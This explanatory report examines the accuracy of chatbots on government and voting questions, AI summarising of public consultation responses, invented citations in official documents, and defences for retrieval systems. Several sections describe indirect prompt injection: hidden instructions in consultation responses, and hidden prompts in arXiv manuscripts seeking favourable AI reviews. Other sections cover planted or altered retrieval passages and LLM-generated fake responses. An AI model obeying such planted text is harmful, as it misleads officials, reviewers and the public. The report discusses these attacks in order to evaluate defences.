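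The models almost never declined to answer, even though they had no way to look anything up. The highest rate for any model was 1.6%. Giving them three sample answers to imitate made six of the models less wordy, but five of those six also scored lower.

The Open Data Institute published some of the errors. GPT-OSS-20B described Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died, as a payment for guardians of a child who had died. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly advised a parent that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order, which could have led to needless legal costs. Qwen3-32B wrongly advised a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. All three are fairly small open models, so these examples are weak evidence about the leading assistants.

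### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% by March 2026. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, which is a stricter requirement than in most of the other tests. Many of the "inaccurate" answers are therefore correct but address only part of the question.

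The share of inaccurate answers from GOV.UK Chat fell from 24% to 10%. The team credits its data scientists and better underlying models, but it has not published how much each contributed or how many answers the 10% figure is based on. It also reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but does not give those assistants' scores.

Accuracy also leaves out the questions the chatbot does not answer. It answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79 out of 100 such questions get an accurate answer, about 9 get an inaccurate or partial one, and 12 get none.

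The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity that helps people on low incomes with tax, ran the only outside check with published examples. In May 2026, it asked the GOV.UK chatbot a series of common tax questions. Some answers were good, according to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). When asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return, the chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold and warned that other circumstances could still require a return.

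The chatbot wrongly said that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a large sum. The chatbot may have applied the rule for gifts between spouses, which usually do not incur the tax.

Another answer was harder to classify. A user with a £33,000 pension asked whether they would have to repay the winter fuel payment, and the chatbot replied "No". That is correct if the pension is the person's only income. But the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so someone with another £3,000 from rent would have to repay. The answer also suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but a reader who stopped at the first line would have missed this.

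LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax looked lower than 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. It gave neither the number of questions nor a percentage. The result is still useful because an average across all topics can hide a weak one, and in tax a single condition often changes the answer.

### MyCity and America.gov

The best-known failure of an official chatbot involved New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city launched in October 2023 to help business owners with local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot running with stronger warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close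 it to save money. The Markup's reporters were looking for errors and did not calculate an error rate, and the models of that period are long out of date.

No one appears to have independently tested America.gov's accuracy. Reporters have tried only a few politically sensitive questions. Lotz found that the chatbot answered questions about the 2020 election, the January 6 attack and Barack Obama's birthplace on launch day, refused them the next morning, and was answering them again by late afternoon. Because results can depend on the hour, a proper test would have to repeat its questions, and most of them should be about ordinary matters such as passports and Medicare.

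### Questions about voting

Election rules are a good test of AI answers about public information because they have exact deadlines, vary from state to state and often change. Innovating for the Public Good, an American non-profit, commissioned the largest study, in which a consultancy tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. The questions were popular searches, copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

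In a sample from October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of answers, or about four in ten of the faulty ones, the error could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

Error rates differed widely between systems. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If each of the seven systems supplied the same number of answers, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%.

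Anthropic questioned the test setup. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story, the company pointed out that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface for software developers. Some of the safeguards in the public version of Claude may not have been active there. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. Outsiders can't settle the question until it publishes that comparison. But some of the errors are clear, such as registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

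The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, used a more demanding standard in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). In June 2026, its researchers asked six models with web search 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. They compared the responses with full answers they had already compiled from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. Of the English responses, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate.

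GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Claude did poorly in both studies, but the Institute also used the API for every model except Meta's, so its result does not resolve Anthropic's objection.

Many errors came from rules that had recently changed. In Arizona, voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file had five calendar days after the election to confirm it in 2026, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days. A voter who relied on the old rule in November could have turned up two days late. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could not by itself disqualify a ballot, but all six models gave an outdated answer about this in at least one language.

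The States United Democracy Center, an American non-profit that works with state officials, got much more favourable results when it tested ChatGPT and Google AI on routine questions about registration, election dates, postal voting and candidates. In late 2025, Google AI made factual errors in 6.9% of responses and ChatGPT in 8.2%. In early 2026, both rates were 0% (*AI and Elections*, 2026).

The zero covers only verifiable errors in what the systems wrote, not omissions. CyberScoop reported that ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about primary elections for governor. Both systems also sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

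Less evidence of this kind is available for Britain. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* cites a test, run before Scotland's May 2026 election, in which chatbots answered 34% of questions incorrectly. They confused candidates, misstated the identification rules and gave the wrong election date.

Chatbots have probably improved a lot since the last American presidential election. In a 2024 test reported in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, most of the expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate, and one answer from Meta's Llama 2 was that Californians could vote by text message. Methods differ too much between tests to measure the improvement.

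### English and Spanish

All six models in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study did worse in Spanish than in English. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, and the share of outdated or inaccurate ones rose from 12% to 18%. About two thirds of the decline came from omissions, such as a missing deadline or an incomplete list of accepted documents. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so length did not indicate completeness. On the simple question of whether someone can vote by post, the share of complete answers fell from 77% to 42%.

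Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of Spanish voting questions in its tests ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish, which makes the answers harder for Spanish speakers to check.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for Welsh. CitizenQuery-UK is entirely in English, although its makers plan to add Welsh. GOV.UK Chat draws only on English pages.

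### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Test | Questions | Systems | Standard of correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majithia and colleagues | 7,355 synthetic questions (500 for ChatGPT models) | 11 models without search | Claims match a reference answer written from GOV.UK | Average score of 0.75 to 0.87, which is not a share of answers |
| Government Digital Service | Questions on all topics, number not published | GOV.UK Chat | Meets all the standards of published guidance | 90% accurate, up from 76% |
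| LITRG | Common tax questions, number not published | GOV.UK Chat | Judgement of tax specialists | Apparently below 90%, no figure given |
| Gardner | Popular Google searches about voting | Seven chatbots and AI search features | Stated facts are correct and current | 13.9% wrong or outdated, 5.9% able to mislead a voter |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 150 voter questions in each language | Six models with search | Correct and complete against official sources | 71% in English, 55% in Spanish |
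| States United Democracy Center | Routine voter questions | ChatGPT and Google AI | No verifiable factual error | Errors fell from 8.2% and 6.9% to 0% |

The table's scores for GOV.UK Chat (90%) and GPT-5.5 (89%) are not directly comparable because the two systems answered different questions about different countries.

Reported error rates depend most on how a study treats partial answers. GOV.UK Chat's winter fuel answer is true for a person with no other income, so it might not be counted as a factual error. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue would probably have classed it as incomplete. CitizenQuery-UK would have given it credit for each claim that matched the reference, and the Government Digital Service might have marked the whole answer as inaccurate.

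A single set of answers can therefore produce several error rates. The Institute's English results give a rate of 6% if only inaccurate answers count as errors, 12% if outdated answers also count, and 29% if anything short of a complete answer counts. The gap was even wider in a study of news questions by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

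Severity is just as hard to compare. The Institute says 12% of answers could mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. But it defines an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, and counting those answers too would bring the figure closer to 29%. The 5.9% in Innovating for the Public Good comes from different people's judgement of severity. None of these studies followed real voters to find out whether anyone lost a vote.

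Declined questions can also distort comparisons of error rates, because some rates count all questions and others count only those answered. If two systems each give 10 wrong answers per 100 questions, one that declines 14 questions is wrong in 11.6% of its answers, and one that declines 32 is wrong in 14.7%.

Search matters because a model's training data cannot include later rule changes. In the Institute's study, only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model had not searched. Anthropic has used more than 600 election prompts to test whether Claude searches the web when it should. CitizenQuery-UK tests models without search, which is a harder task than most people now give their assistants. Its questions may be easier in another way, because each was written from a single page and so was certain to have an answer.

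The wording of a question can also determine whether the answer includes the crucial detail. Utah asks postal voters to write four identifying digits on the ballot envelope, but if the digits are missing, officials can verify the signature instead. When the Institute asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. When it asked broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 4 of those explained the signature check. Users often don't know which rule to ask about, so tests with precise questions may make chatbots look better than they are.

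The Institute made chatbots look worse by picking several of its ten states because their rules had changed recently or were in dispute. Its researchers warn against treating the results as a national average. They also asked each question only once. Real users have accounts and past conversations that can change the answer. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers studying this effect think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy.

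Three of the voting studies tested ChatGPT, with different results. It made no factual errors in early 2026, failed to give a complete answer 11% of the time in June, and was wrong or outdated on about one voting question in ten in October. This does not mean that it got worse. The States United Democracy Center's second round and the Institute's study both covered Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, but the Center asked routine questions, while more than half of the Institute's questions concerned each state's unusual or changing rules. ChatGPT was also changing. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company planned to show voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit, starting in the autumn.

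Comparing systems within one study is safer than comparing them across studies, because every system answered the same questions and was judged by the same standard. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark in the Institute's test is too large to dismiss, even though the researchers had to test Muse Spark by hand. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64% and Grok 4.3 at 66% is about three answers out of 150 and could easily be chance.

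### Compared with what people would otherwise use

A 10% error rate may be better or worse than that of the sources people use now. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that chatbots should be judged against the realistic alternative, since few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an internet search instead, but he now finds AI tools increasingly accurate. This is his opinion rather than a measurement. The best direct comparison is NPR's test of foreign propaganda, in which complete failures were less common for chatbots than for search engines, but it did not cover deadlines or benefit rules.

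Most of these studies check chatbot answers against official websites, so anyone who finds the right page and understands it will do at least as well as the chatbot. The studies did not measure how many people manage that. The Government Digital Service ran 99 usability tests during its first pilot, each with five timed tasks. It has reported that the chatbot saves people time, but not whether they reach the right answer more often than by browsing the website.

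The chatbot studies include no accuracy figure for British government helplines, which receive more than 100,000 calls a day, to compare with the 90%. Helpline staff do make mistakes. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office made 420 test calls to the Medicare helpline and got accurate answers to 61% of them. That result is too old to show that a chatbot would do better today. A helpline adviser can also ask about a caller's other income before answering a question about the winter fuel payment, which GOV.UK Chat failed to do.

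## When AI summarises public submissions and drafts official documents

In a public consultation, members of the public write answers to the government's questions. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and has begun to use language models to sort the responses.

A consultation tool has to read every response, group them into themes and count how many people raised each one, whereas a chatbot needs only a few passages to answer a question. The tool can mislead officials without writing a false sentence, by leaving out a theme, putting an objection in the wrong group or miscounting. No official page gives the right result, so evaluators compare the tool with people who sorted the same responses, and those people often disagree with each other. Many respondents also have a stake in the outcome. For example, a clinic owner who comments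 on new rules for clinics would like the summary to favour clinics.

### How Consult sorts responses

The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built the British government's tool, Consult. According to the UK government's *innovation and prototyping* page, Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027.

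The Government Digital Service published a transparency record for Consult in May 2025, when the tool was still in development and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The software first adds background to each consultation question so that it makes sense on its own. The model then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The software uses these labels to divide the responses into batches, and the model lists the themes in each batch. Next, the model merges similar themes into a much shorter list and rewrites them in neutral language. Finally, it assigns each response to any themes that fit and gives a reason.

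Because the themes are worded neutrally, a count may not show which side people took. A theme called "cost to clinics" could include respondents who think a licence fee is too high and others who think it is worth paying. Officials need the agreement labels to separate the two groups, but in an early test these labels matched a senior adviser's judgement only about 85% of the time.

People check Consult's work at two points. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes both checks in the tool's first live test, a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four policy staff first reviewed the themes, which they could merge, split, rename or add to. For example, they split a theme about all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each. They found three sample responses per theme too few to judge by, so the team raised the number to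 ten. After they had approved the list and Consult had assigned the responses, six reviewers checked the results. They saw each response beside a list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and changed any they disagreed with.

### How closely it agrees with people

The evaluations use an F1 score, which combines precision and recall as the CitizenQuery score does. If Consult assigns a response to theme A and the reviewer assigns it to A and C, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

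The Scottish consultation drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger test for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers about disability benefits. The Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry came between these two, and the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports the results.

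| Test | Sorting left unchanged | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, reviewers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 60% | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | Not given | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| DWP, main consultation | 73% | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| DWP, campaign responses, first round | Not given | 0.46 and 0.42 | About 0.48 |
| DWP, campaign responses, second round | Not given | 0.86 | Not measured |

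The Incubator for AI concludes from the main DWP result that Consult is at least as good as a human process. The test can't show this, because every reviewer started from Consult's choices. People who edit the same draft independently tend to end up closer to the draft than to each other, even if the draft is poor. Suppose Consult assigns a response to themes A and B, then one reviewer adds C and another removes B. Consult's F1 score is 0.8 with the first reviewer and 0.67 with the second, but the two reviewers score only 0.5 with each other. A tired reviewer who changes nothing is also counted as agreeing perfectly with Consult.

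Consult did less well in an earlier, much smaller test, in which two policy advisers labelled 600 responses themselves. Their themes agreed with a supervisor's 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 62% for Consult. The test was better designed, but it is weak evidence about the current version because the tool has since changed. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* used both designs for a similar tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute. It compared the tool's output with analysis by people who had not seen that output, and separately with corrections by people who had. Consult needs a large test that compares its output with analysis by people who have not seen it.

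The campaign results are harder to interpret. In the first round, reviewers agreed slightly more with each other than with Consult, even though they had started from its choices. This suggests they were correcting the same mistakes. Consult's score nearly doubled in the second round. The Incubator does not explain the increase, but policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between rounds of the main consultation, and the same may have happened here.

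Officials usually care more about which themes were most common than about exact counts, and Consult ranked themes fairly well. Themes raised in at least 5% of DWP answers moved half a place in the ranking on average after review, and none moved more than three places. Reviewers changed Consult's work about equally often for answers from people with and without a disability (27.0% and 27.6%).

Even small changes can alter which theme ranks first, though. On one Scottish question, Consult's most common theme appeared in 318 responses and its second in 277. After review, the first theme had 250 responses and the second had 329. Makinson and colleagues describe the top three as unchanged, which is true of the themes in it but not of their order. An official who relied on Consult's count would have named the wrong theme as the public's main concern.

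### Hidden instructions and mass-produced replies

Consult's developers do not alter the free-text responses before the model reads them, so any instruction a respondent includes reaches the model along with the developers' own, as in any indirect prompt injection. The model looks for themes in a whole batch at once, so an instruction in one response could affect how it treats the others. The model might add a theme that hardly anyone raised, or leave out an objection that many people made. The software checks the output's format, but a list with a missing theme can still pass that check.

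Such an attack would probably have little effect on the themes of a large consultation, because other batches would supply the missing theme. A consultation with a few hundred responses has less protection, because it may fit into one or two batches. The Government Digital Service's record lists bias, opaque decisions, specialist language and legal concerns among Consult's risks, but not hidden instructions.

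A similar problem has been documented in academic publishing, where journals and conferences ask researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers use AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes 18 manuscripts on the website arXiv in July 2025 that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Some requested a positive review, while the most elaborate gave a detailed framework for the evaluation. One defence was that the text was a trap for reviewers who used AI improperly. The paper rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the manuscript's authors, and a harmless instruction would have worked just as well as a trap. The true number of such manuscripts may be higher, because authors can remove the text before publication.

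These cases show that people with a stake in an AI-assisted decision will try to influence it, but not that any attempt worked. The Scottish and DWP evaluations of Consult mention neither hidden instructions in the responses nor a search for them, so they are little evidence about whether anyone has tried hiding instructions in a public consultation response.

A simpler way to shift a summary is to send a lot of responses. Suppose 100 of 2,000 respondents (5%) object to a licence fee. If somebody uses a language model to write 500 more objections, all worded differently, the share rises to 600 of 2,500 (24%). Even if Consult sorted every response correctly, the summary would still give a false picture of public opinion.

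Organised campaigns do the same thing openly and legitimately, and they can dominate a consultation. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns run by environmental and campaigning groups. Only 1,605 people used the official online form. If the Commission had pooled all the responses, the summary would mostly have described the views of the campaigns' supporters.

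The Commission sorted the responses by origin before combining any. It merged campaign answers into the main analysis only where the campaign had asked essentially the same question, and it noted where this had greatly increased the numbers. It considered the rest separately, including 970 responses that followed a single template. In addition to Consult's sorting, policy experts individually read the long submissions from regulators, companies and charities.

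This method depends on knowing which responses belong to a campaign. Identical letters are easy to find, and the four groups did not hide their involvement. Hundreds of differently worded replies from someone posing as many members of the public would be much harder to identify. Officials can reduce the damage by using consultations to collect arguments rather than counting responses as votes, since repeating an argument adds nothing new.

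### Invented citations in official documents

Some official documents have cited papers that do not exist, with plausible titles and real researchers' names, like the citations that language models invent. In the best-documented case, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new rules in June 2026 for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The rules required programmes to teach "body literacy", or how a healthy body works, and the grant notices cited seven articles in support.

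Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the counties and organisations that sued over the rules, looked up each article. Two seemed not to exist, and three were not in the journals named, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). Those three citations listed real researchers who had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, but the articles did not support the department's claims. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion at length, reports that one of these articles was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex.

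Judge Christopher Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) blocked part of the policy on 19 August while the case continues. In the accompanying opinion, the judge called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". AI use is an inference from the errors, and HHS did not answer The Washington Post's request for comment. Beyond the citations, the judge found the policy "likely arbitrary and capricious" because HHS had failed to justify several of its requirements, according to a statement from Public Citizen, an American advocacy group.

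HHS had been in a similar position a year earlier. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that the White House's "MAHA Report" on children's health, an assessment led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., included references that appeared to be AI-generated. At least 21 of the 522 scientific footnotes in the first version linked to dead pages, which can happen to genuine references too, but several of the cited studies did not exist.

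Contractors can introduce the same errors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a report on nurse and doctor shortages that Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province. The report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, counts five cases worldwide in which AI errors of this kind caused trouble for governments. The count includes only cases that somebody caught, so it does not show how common the problem is.

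An invented citation can also spread once a government publishes it, because a chatbot that answers from official websites could retrieve the document and repeat its claim.

### What a reviewer can check before publication

A live chatbot answers within seconds, so a person can't review each answer first. A consultation report or grant notice normally takes weeks or months to prepare, and the reviewer has only one document, with fixed sources, to check. Someone could have looked up the seven articles cited in the HHS notices in an afternoon. Looking up the 522 footnotes in the MAHA report, at five minutes each, would have taken one person about 44 hours. The reviewer also has to read the articles, because a real citation may not support the claim.

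Checking a summary of public comments takes longer than producing it. Consult sorted the Water Commission's responses in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If 22 hours was the total for all staff, they averaged less than two seconds for each of the 50,114 responses, so they must have read only a sample. At the DWP test's median of 19 seconds per review, 22 hours would cover about 4,200 responses. In May 2025, the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response, although they would still review the themes and how Consult had sorted responses into them.

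A reviewer who sees only the finished summary will miss any theme that is not in it. The Scottish test shows how easily this can happen. Both Consult and the reviewers could mark a response as "Other" if it gave a reason that no theme covered. Consult used this label 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they also removed Consult's label "No reason given", because Consult had missed the person's reason.

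Consult did not cause all of the gaps. Some "Other" labels were reviewers' mistakes, and reviewers later realised that Consult's original long list had included most of the missing themes, which were lost when Consult and the policy staff shortened it. In later consultations, staff have therefore started from the long list, which should help prevent such gaps.

In the DWP test, Consult had no way to mark a theme as missing from the list, so only people could notice one. They found missing themes in 4.5% of answers, or roughly 3,200 of the 70,738 in the main round. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this low figure as a sign that the list included all the common themes. But once officials stop reading every response, most answers with missing themes will go unnoticed.

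Rare themes are also the least tested. The DWP ranking comparison excluded any theme that fewer than 5% of answers raised, so on a question with 5,000 answers it could leave out a point that 240 people made. The cutoff makes sense for a test of rankings, but a rare point can matter a great deal, for example if it comes from the only respondents with a particular medical condition. Consult also misses themes more often than it adds wrong ones. DWP reviewers added a theme to an answer 19,047 times and removed one 6,498 times.

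Officials can find some of these omissions by reading a random sample of the original responses before they look at the themes. If 2% of responses raise a missing theme, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98^150). At the Scottish reviewers' median of 23 seconds per response, this would take about an hour. Officials should also look separately at the responses that Consult assigned to no theme, where a missing theme is most likely to be. A random sample will usually miss an argument that only one respondent makes, such as a hospital's point about a drafting error in the proposal. The Water Commission had experts read the long submissions individually, which is better suited to finding such arguments.

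## Checking sources before the model uses them

An agency that keeps a bad document out of the source collection doesn't have to rely on the model to resist it or on a reviewer to notice its effects. Most available checks cover where a document came from, how old it is or who approved it. Few test whether it is true, so each check lets some errors through.

### Permitted sites and document types

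The simplest check is a list of websites that the system may use. It works well against impostor sites, because their addresses are not on the list.

But checking a page against a list of sites only confirms its address, and an official site can contain text that no official wrote. The nursery owner's hidden sentence in the earlier example of a council directory would pass, as would an employer's job advert or a letter attached to a planning application. An official page that still gives a benefit as £80 after it has risen to £84 would pass too. An operator can keep out some of the third-party text by permitting only parts of a site, such as a council's benefits guidance but not its planning register.

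No list of sites covers text that users supply themselves. America.gov accepts PDF uploads, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). A user might upload a fraudulent letter that appears to come from the tax office and ask what to do about it.

GOV.UK Chat filters documents by type, mainly to avoid personal data. This kind of filtering can also exclude types that often contain outside text or go out of date, such as consultation responses and old news releases. But it can remove needed information too, because a news release may be the only page about a scheme that ministers announced yesterday. The filter also depends on correct labels, and it can't detect a wrong figure in a correctly labelled guidance page.

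An operator can rank doubtful sources lower instead of excluding them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that multiplies a passage's search score by a reliability score for its source. Suppose a forum post has a search score of 0.90 and a reliability score of 0.5, while an official page has 0.80 and 1.0. The post's final score is 0.45 and the page's is 0.80, so the page ranks first. Somebody has to choose the reliability scores, though, and a high score for an official site also raises the ranking of any wrong page on it.

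### Freshness and versions

A freshness check flags pages that nobody has updated for too long, and a version check makes sure the collection holds only the latest copy of each page. These checks deal with pages that a department forgot to update. The time limit for the freshness check is hard to set because it depends on the subject. A page on registering a death may stay correct for ten years, while a page of benefit rates goes out of date every April.

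Even a sensible limit can miss a change made at an unusual time. Most American taxpayers subtract a fixed amount, the standard deduction, from their income before working out their tax. A law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 raised it for single people from $15,000 to $15,750, as Columbia Gorge News reported, and the increase applied to the tax year already under way. The IRS included the new amount in its yearly notice that October, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Annual inflation adjustments announced for tax year 2026*. All summer, a freshness check timed to that notice would have passed a page that still listed $15,000. To catch such cases, an agency would also have to review the affected pages whenever a new law passes.

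Two different figures can also both be correct. The IRS page *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions* lists $15,750 for 2025 and $16,100 for 2026. A version check would not remove either amount, so the software must keep each one with its year when it splits the page into chunks.

### Hidden text

Before the software splits a page into chunks, it can delete any text that a browser would not display. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists removing hidden prompts from web pages as one way to protect retrieval. This should stop many of the crude injections now on the web, since most of those that Khodayari and colleagues found were in hidden text. It does not remove false statements or instructions in visible text.

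Deleting hidden text carelessly can also remove genuine guidance. Many government pages keep some sections closed until the reader clicks on them, and include written descriptions of images for blind users. A cleaning program that treated all of this as hidden text might delete the exception to a rule and leave the rule. PDFs need a separate check because their text layer can also contain text that readers don't see.

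### Signed provenance and insider edits

Digital signatures make provenance records very hard to forge. The publisher's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the document's text. The chatbot's software checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A system that accepts only documents that pass this check therefore keeps out forgeries and pages altered after publication.

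A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the text, but not that the text is true. Patil (2026) states formally in *RAGShield* that, against an insider who holds a valid key, a defence that checks only signatures is no better than no defence. If an employee changes £84 to £80 and publishes the page, the system signs the false figure just as it would the true one. The same happens if the edit is an honest mistake, or if an outsider has stolen the employee's password.

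The department therefore has to control who can approve a change. Besides approvals and logs, Natanzi and Tang recommend separation of duties and careful key management. For example, a change to a benefit amount or deadline could require signatures from two officials, so a dishonest employee would need an accomplice or a stolen account.

Software can compare each new version of a page with the last one, character by character. GOV.UK Chat already receives a copy of every page that changes, so it could hold back any page with a changed figure until a second person confirms the change. This would catch an edit to a single digit, even if the figure appears nowhere else. But each April, hundreds of correct pages could be waiting for approval just as people need the new rates.

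### Comparing sources

If the same fact appears in several places, an altered copy will disagree with the others. Comparing them helps only if the sources are independent. Patil counts two sources as independent if they publish a figure through different channels, such as an agency's own guidance and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Two web pages that take a benefit rate from the same internal table are effectively one source, because an error in the table appears on both.

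The majority of sources can also be wrong. In the days after the 2025 tax law, most pages about the standard deduction probably still listed $15,000, so a system that followed the majority would have rejected a page that an official had just corrected. Having a person look into a disagreement about an official figure is safer than settling it by an automatic vote.

### How RobustRAG limits a planted passage

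In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it uses the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence, RobustRAG, that prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately. A false statement or hidden instruction in one passage can then corrupt only the answer drawn from that passage. The software combines the answers and limits how much any one can contribute.

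For a multiple-choice question, the software simply counts votes. Suppose an attacker can plant at most k′ passages, and N₁ and N₂ are the votes for the most common and second most common answers among the genuine passages that remain. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the result cannot change if

N₁ − N₂ > k′

In the example of the council's flood repair grant, the true deadline is 31 March, and the choices are the possible dates. The system retrieves ten passages, one of them planted. Of the nine genuine ones, four give 31 March, one old notice gives another date, and four don't mention a deadline, so the model abstains on those four. The margin is 4 − 1 = 3, which is more than 1, so the planted passage cannot change the answer. But if the council's own page is the only genuine passage that gives a deadline, the margin is 1, and one planted passage can cause a tie.

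Free-text answers are harder to count because "31 March" and "the end of March" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that appear often enough. The model then writes a final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least three answers or a fifth of them, whichever was fewer. The filter would drop a keyword that came only from one planted passage if there were ten answers, but keep it if there were five or fewer, so it is weakest when few passages address the question.

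A second version works while the model is writing. At each step, it adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate passages and picks the token with the highest total. No passage can contribute more than 1 to a token's total, which again limits the attacker's influence.

Xiang and colleagues work out the guarantee for the keyword version by identifying every keyword that an attacker could push into or keep out of the final list, then trying all the combinations. A question counts as guaranteed only if every combination leads to a correct answer. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. The table shows the results for Llama 2 with ten passages, one of them planted, on 100 questions from each set. The multiple-choice row uses voting and the other two use keywords.

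| Question set | Correct, no defence or attack | Correct, no defence, planted instruction | Correct, RobustRAG, no attack | Correct, RobustRAG, planted instruction | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, multiple choice | 79% | Not given | 78% | Not given | 69% |
| News, short answer | 61% | 1% | 64% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answer | 57% | 2% | 56% | 55% | 31% |

RobustRAG performed much better against the tested attack than its guaranteed minimum, which is calculated for the worst possible attack. The guaranteed share fell as the number of planted passages rose, and reached zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

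The guarantee is weaker for public services than these results suggest. It assumes that the genuine passages are correct, so it does not protect against errors on official pages. It also requires several passages that support the same answer, but government websites often state a rule only once. An operator can measure how many test questions meet the guarantee's condition, but cannot certify the answer to a new question, because the calculation requires the correct answer and passages known to be genuine.

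Answering from each passage separately can also disconnect a rule from its exception. If one passage gives the 20-hour limit on work for foreign students and another gives the 10-hour limit for lower-level courses, no single answer draws on both. Basing each answer on a group of passages helps, and in one test with groups of three, a 7-point loss of accuracy disappeared. But ten passages then make only four groups, so an attacker needs fewer planted passages to succeed.

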